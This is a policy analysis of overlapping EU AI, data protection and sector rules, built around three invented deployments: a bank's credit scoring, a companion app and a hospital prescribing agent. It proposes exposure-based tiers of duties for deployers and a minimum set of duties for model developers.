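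Outsiders also see little of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check how it reached them. A regulator could examine such evidence in confidence, but California receives only a summary written by the developer.

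## Where the rules overlap and what they miss

A single AI deployment can trigger duties under several European laws at once or under hardly any. The number depends more on how each law words its trigger than on how much harm the deployment could do. Three invented deployments illustrate this:

- A bank scores four million loan applicants a year with bought-in software. The software company built it on another developer's large language model.
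- A company with 30 staff runs a companion app with six million users in the EU. The app uses a small open-weight model that the company adapted.
- A hospital uses an agent that reads test results and can change the prescriptions of 300 patients. It bought the agent from a supplier, which also built it on a large model.

### Three deployments under the same laws

We assume that both large models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The table shows the AI Act's high-risk duties as already in force, although they don't start until 2027 and 2028.

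| Deployment | Trigger | Who bears the duty | Work that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Automated decisions with serious effects (GDPR) | Bank | Data protection impact assessment and officer |
| Bank | Credit scoring of individuals (AI Act) | Software company | Risk management, testing, documentation |
| Bank | Credit scoring of individuals (AI Act) | Bank | Human oversight, monitoring, logs, notices to applicants, fundamental rights impact assessment |
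| Bank | Contract with a technology supplier (DORA) | Bank | Entry in the register of suppliers |
| Bank | Training compute (AI Act) | Model developer | Model evaluations, protection against theft, incident reports |
| Companion app | Intimate data at large scale (GDPR) | App company | Data protection impact assessment and officer |
| Companion app | People talk to an AI system (AI Act) | App company | Telling users that it is an AI, marking generated content |
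| Hospital agent | Health data, and automated decisions with serious effects (GDPR) | Hospital | Data protection impact assessment and officer |
| Hospital agent | Medical device that an outside body must check (AI Act and device law) | Supplier | Device approval, risk management, testing, documentation |
| Hospital agent | Medical device that an outside body must check (AI Act and device law) | Hospital | Human oversight, monitoring, logs |
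| Hospital agent | Training compute (AI Act) | Model developer | Model evaluations, protection against theft, incident reports |

The companion app has the most users and the fewest duties. The Digital Services Act does not cover it, because it is neither a platform nor a search engine. If all six million people used it every week and OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT applied to it, about 9,000 a week would show signs of suicidal planning. Yet no duty in the table explicitly requires the company to test what the app tells these people. A strict data protection regulator might expect the impact assessment to cover emotional harm as well as leaks, but the GDPR does not explicitly require this.

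The AI Act bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social situation to distort their behaviour and cause significant harm (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025, *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*). That would cover an app that deliberately preys on lonely teenagers, but probably not one that merely gives poor answers. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that covers addictive design and unfair personalisation, according to Pliauškaitė in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*. It could limit tricks that keep users talking, but a rule against addictive design would not test how the app handles a crisis.

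The hospital's duties are heavier, and they hardly depend on the number of patients. The table does not specify how closely someone must watch the agent. The AI Act requires human oversight, but it does not explicitly require a doctor to approve a change of dose before a patient takes it. Whether approval is needed depends on the supplier's instructions and the hospital's rules.

### When two duties are the same work

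The bank's two impact assessments are the clearest case of double counting. If the data protection assessment takes 400 hours and the rights assessment 300, and 250 hours of each go on describing the same process, people and safeguards, merging them would cut the total from 700 hours to 450. The other 50 hours of the rights assessment, on matters such as discrimination and complaints, are not duplicate work, because the data protection assessment may not cover them.

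Other duties look alike but need different people to carry them out. The developer can test whether its model helps someone write malicious code, which the bank cannot do. The software company can check its scores on data from many lenders before it sells the product. Only the bank can see that the scores work badly for seasonal workers in one of its regions. All three might call their work a risk assessment, but dropping any one of these assessments would leave a risk that nobody else could find.

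Duties to report incidents partly overlap. If an attacker alters the bank's credit scores and copies the applicants' files, the bank may have to report the leak to the data protection regulator and the faulty scores to the authority for the AI Act. It should be able to describe the attack once for both. But the data protection regulator still has to protect the people whose data were stolen, while the AI Act authority has to decide whether the system is safe to switch back on.

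One failure can also breach two laws. Under the GDPR, a lender may rely on its "legitimate interests" as the legal ground for using personal data, provided that applicants' rights do not outweigh them. Graux and colleagues argue that no organisation can plausibly meet this condition with an AI system that is itself unlawful. A lender that broke the AI Act could therefore also lose its legal ground for using the data, and face two fines for using one system.

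A conflict between laws is worse than an overlap, because a company cannot solve it by doing more work. A bank may need data on applicants' ethnic origin to check whether its scores disadvantage an ethnic minority, but the GDPR normally forbids it to use such data. The original AI Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. In July 2026 the European Union extended the exception to deployers and to other AI systems and models. The bank may now use the data if it strictly needs them to detect or correct serious bias and no other data would do. It must keep them secure, not pass them on, and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

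### What studies of overlap have found

Researchers warned about these problems before the AI Act became law. CEPS (2022), a Brussels think tank, compared the proposal with 14 other EU laws to look for gaps and inconsistencies. Among other things, it asked whether a system the Act calls high-risk should automatically need a data protection impact assessment. Graux and colleagues found that the final Act still did not settle this.

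Graux and colleagues wrote their study for the European Parliament's industry committee. They used legal analysis and a review of earlier research to compare the Act with nine sets of EU rules, including data protection, platform and cybersecurity law. This method can establish that two duties overlap, but it can't measure how many hours companies lose to the overlap. They finished in September 2025, before the 2026 amendments and before most of the Act applied.

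Graux and colleagues conclude that each law is well targeted, but that together the laws create duplicate and sometimes unclear duties, notably the data protection and rights assessments. "High risk" also has a different meaning in each of the two laws. Under the GDPR it depends on how likely and how severe the harm from particular processing is, and under the AI Act it depends on a system's legal class. The companion app is high-risk under the GDPR but not under the AI Act. Graux and colleagues think a common definition would save work but could erase the different kinds of protection the two laws offer.

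Updates raise a harder problem. If a software company changes the scoring system it sells to banks, it may have to assess the product again, but it is less clear when a bank must redo its own assessment for a change it did not make and may not understand. If 200 lenders each spent 40 hours assessing the same update, the work would take 8,000 hours in total, and they might reach different conclusions. If none of them reassessed it, their existing assessments would be out of date. As a sensible compromise, the software company could tell every customer what changed and which groups of applicants it tested, so that each lender only has to check the effect on its own applicants.

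In 2025, the European Banking Authority mapped the AI Act onto EU banking and payments law, with credit scoring as its main case. It found no significant contradictions, but expected banks to need some effort to fit the two together. This means a bank can obey both sets of rules, though it may have to repeat some work.

The European Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) are late with their joint guidance on the AI Act and the GDPR. In June 2026, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year, but no draft seems to have appeared by early December. The two bodies have worked together this way before. In October 2025, they endorsed joint guidelines on data protection and the EU's competition rules for large digital companies, according to the EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting* (2025).

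The guidance is more developed for very large platforms and search engines. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), a company that identifies systemic risks in its service will probably also have to write a data protection impact assessment. It can save work only by reusing evidence from its systemic risk assessment.

### Four ways to remove duplicate work

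The simplest remedy for overlap is to apply only the heavier duty, as the EU does with a bank's global and domestic capital buffers. That works less well for assessments. If the bank in the example kept only its data protection assessment, it would save 300 hours instead of the 250 it saves by merging the two. The extra 50 hours would come from dropping the work on discrimination and complaints, which takes less than a twentieth of a second per applicant.

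Another remedy is to accept compliance with one law as compliance with another. A high-risk AI system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, now counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This is reasonable because both laws require protection against attackers. But security doesn't make a system's answers right, and a secure scoring program can still reject people it should accept. Graux and colleagues also warn that the two laws' security requirements only partly match, so companies may be unsure how much the concession covers.

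The hospital agent's supplier gets a similar concession, because a single procedure under medical device law also covers the AI Act's requirements. In September 2026 the TÜV-Verband warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform of device law could go further and take medical devices out of the AI Act's main regime. The TÜV-Verband represents German testing and certification companies, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. The European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal for the reform, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

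Machinery has already left the AI Act's main regime. The Commission must reflect a list of the Act's articles in machinery law, but the list concerns the product and its provider and omits the deployer's duties in Article 26. If medical devices followed the same path, hospital patients should worry. The supplier would still have to design the agent so that people could oversee it, but the hospital might no longer have a duty under AI law to assign someone to oversee it.

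Extending an existing assessment avoids this loss, since a company adds the missing questions to a document it already has to write. Graux and colleagues recommend that authorities recognise each other's assessments, and the EU has since let deployers reuse their data protection assessment in the rights assessment. The same approach could fill a gap in the rules for the companion app. Its company already has to assess its use of intimate data, so the law could require that assessment to cover emotional dependence and how the app responds to suicidal users. However, one organisation can't extend another's assessment. The hospital can attach the developer's test results to its own document, but it can't carry out the tests.

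Naming one lead authority does more to prevent contradictory orders than to reduce paperwork. Under the 2026 amendments, only the Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act against the provider when the same company or corporate group makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. The main exceptions are regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts, and systems from law enforcement bodies or financial institutions.

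These lines can put similar products under different authorities. A national authority supervises the bank's software company because the company did not make the model it uses. If the model's developer sold the same scoring software itself, the AI Office would supervise the developer and a national authority would supervise the bank. The hospital agent would stay under national supervision even if the model's developer sold it, because it is a medical device. A national authority that suspects a breach in an area the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will. Data protection regulators keep their own powers, so the lead authority leads only on the AI Act.

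All four remedies risk weakening the rules as they simplify them. The EU's data protection authorities supported simpler AI rules in January 2026 but insisted that they not lower the protection of fundamental rights, according to the EDPB's *114th Plenary meeting* (2026). A month later, a study for the European Parliament found that the Commission's simplification proposals tended to weaken standards, as reported in Agence Europe's *Independent study by European Parliament confirms accusations of “deregulation”*. Extending an assessment is the safest of the four for the bank, because it removes only the repeated hours. Accepting compliance with one law as compliance with another works for narrow technical requirements that both laws test in the same way. The heavier-duty rule should be limited to capital and other things measured in a common unit.

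### A minimum for developers and tiers for deployers

These remedies could give the companion app a duty that matches its exposure only by adding questions to its assessment. A combined design could do so more systematically, by giving developers a minimum set of duties based on capability and deployers further duties based on exposure.

The minimum would apply to any model above a compute threshold, and to any smaller model that tests show to be dangerous. Its developer would have to test for dangerous abilities, protect the weights, report serious incidents and tell businesses that build on the model about its known weaknesses. These duties would not depend on users, revenue or release, so they would also cover the restricted research model and models that a developer uses only in-house.

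For deployers, a single exposure score is tempting but would hide too much. It is better to let each part of exposure trigger the safeguard that suits it:

| Part of exposure | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected in a year, or decisions if there are more | Under 10,000: a contact for complaints | 10,000 to 1 million: yearly figures on errors and complaints | Over 1 million: a yearly outside audit |
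| Sensitivity of data | Names and addresses: basic security | Income and debts: strict limits on access and reuse | Health and intimate conversations: early deletion and tests for leaks |
| Irreversibility | Easy to correct: correction on request | Costly to correct: a person reviews disputed decisions within days | Possibly permanent: a qualified person approves the action first |

The figures are invented, and a legislator would need evidence to set real ones. The safeguards in each row are cumulative, so a deployer in the high tier also has the duties of the lower tiers.

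The bank is in the high tier for people and the middle tier for data and irreversibility. It would need an outside audit and a quick review for applicants who dispute a refusal. The hospital agent makes more decisions than it has patients, but even at two changes per patient each week it makes only about 31,000 a year. That puts it in the middle tier for numbers and the high tier for data and irreversibility. A single score that gave one, two and three points for low, middle and high would be seven for the bank and eight for the hospital. It would treat them almost alike, even though they need different safeguards, an auditor for the bank and a pharmacist for the hospital.

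The design has a flaw, because the companion app is in the high tier on every row and nobody can approve each of its replies before a user reads it. For systems that only talk, the high tier for irreversibility would have to require something else, such as testing the app's answers to users in danger before every release and handing those users over to a trained person. Legislators would have to write such alternatives for each broad kind of system, and some would fit badly.

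Cost is also a fair objection. A €150,000 audit would cost 2.5 cents per user of the app, but that is roughly the pay of two of the company's 30 staff. The bank could easily afford it. Still, the audit would cover six million people's conversations, and a company that cannot afford one at that size probably should not grow further until it can.

The new tiers would also create double counting if lawmakers added them on top of the present rules. A deployer should be able to record the tiers in the impact assessment it already writes. But software that uses no personal data, such as the program that controls the chemicals added to a city's water, would need a separate document.

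### Jumps, splits and late counts

Under the current tiers, a company that goes from affecting 999,999 people to 1,000,001 has to start paying for an audit. The audit could instead grow gradually with the number of people affected. The auditor might check three randomly chosen cases for every 1,000 people, up to a maximum of 3,000 cases. A company affecting 100,000 people would then pay for 300 checks, and one affecting a million or more would pay for 3,000.

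The maximum makes sense because the accuracy of a random sample depends mostly on the size of the sample. If the true error rate is 2 per cent, 3,000 cases will usually give an estimate within about half a percentage point of it, whether the company affects one million people or four million. With 300 cases, the margin is about 1.6 points. An auditor would still need extra cases from small groups, since a group that makes up 1 per cent of the people affected would supply only about 30 of the 3,000.

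A company could also split its service to stay in a lower tier. The companion app's owner, for example, could divide its users among seven apps with about 860,000 users each. The remedy is to add up the users of all services under common ownership that share a model or a design. People who use two of the apps would be counted twice, so the company should remove duplicates where its user accounts allow. Common ownership is fairly easy to establish, because company and tax law already depend on it.

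A six-month average also lags behind a service that is growing fast. A rule could respond sooner by placing a company in the tier after any single month above the line. To discourage companies from shedding users for a few weeks to escape the tier, it could let them leave only after 12 months below the line.

A single month's numbers can also mislead, because an app may go viral and then fade. The cheaper duties could start at once, and the audit only if the numbers stay high for three months. This delay matters less than it would under a pure user count, because the duties for intimate data and irreversible harm would apply from the first user.

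### Irreversible actions at small and large scale

The hospital agent shows why irreversibility needs its own row. It serves only 300 patients, too few to reach a threshold meant for mass services, but one wrong dose of a blood thinner can kill. Suppose the agent makes two changes per patient each week, or 600 in all, and a tenth of them could do lasting harm. Having a pharmacist check those 60 changes, at three minutes each, takes three hours a week.

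At national scale, the same duty becomes a limit on what the agent may do. With 12 million patients and the same rate of changes, pharmacists would have to approve 2.4 million changes a week, which would take 120,000 hours, or about 3,000 full-time staff. A health service that would not hire them could let the agent suggest changes to dangerous medicines but not make them, though somebody would still have to read the suggestions. It could also narrow the list of patients. It would be tempted to let the agent keep making changes and cut each check to ten seconds, so the rule would need to set a minimum standard for approval.

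Someone also has to decide which actions are irreversible, and a deployer saves money by calling its agent's actions easy to correct. A published list of irreversible harms would help, and could include death, lasting injury, the loss of a home, deportation and the disclosure of intimate secrets. The hospital would then classify the agent's permissions one by one, since doubling a dose of insulin can do far more lasting harm than repeating a prescription for skin cream.

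### When thousands of small deployers share a model

The tiers still miss exposure that is spread across many organizations. If 2,000 small lenders each score 2,000 applicants with the same software, together they affect as many people as the bank does. But each lender is in the low tier for number of people affected, so none needs an audit or has to publish its errors. The same failure to aggregate leaves supervisors looking at one bank's suppliers at a time.

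The software company should carry the duty that depends on the combined total. It can correct the software for every lender, and one audit of 3,000 cases from across its customers would cost much less than 2,000 separate audits. Each lender would keep the duties that only it can perform, such as answering complaints and reviewing disputed refusals. Lenders could make the count possible by reporting how many applicants they score and with which product, much as financial firms already register their technology suppliers.

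If the large bank bought the same software, its four million applicants would appear in both its own count and the software company's. Adding the two counts would count those applicants twice. Setting each firm's duties by its own count would not, because the bank controls how it uses the scores and the company controls how the software produces them. The auditor could use one sample of cases for both firms, checking the software's errors for the company and the bank's handling of those errors for the bank.

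Twenty software companies might depend on one developer's model. The developer could then owe a few duties based on their combined exposure, but only for what it controls. For example, it might have to warn customers before it changes the model and keep the old version available while they test the new one. It should not be responsible for the cut-off score a lender sets.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. If 3,000 tiny companies each ran a companion app for 2,000 people on the same downloaded model, they would have six million users in total. There would be no intermediary software company between them and the developer, and the developer would not know that most of the apps existed. A regulator could commission one set of tests for €150,000, recover the cost by charging €50 per app, and publish safer settings. But it would first have to find all 3,000 companies, and the tests would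 help less where companies had altered the model.
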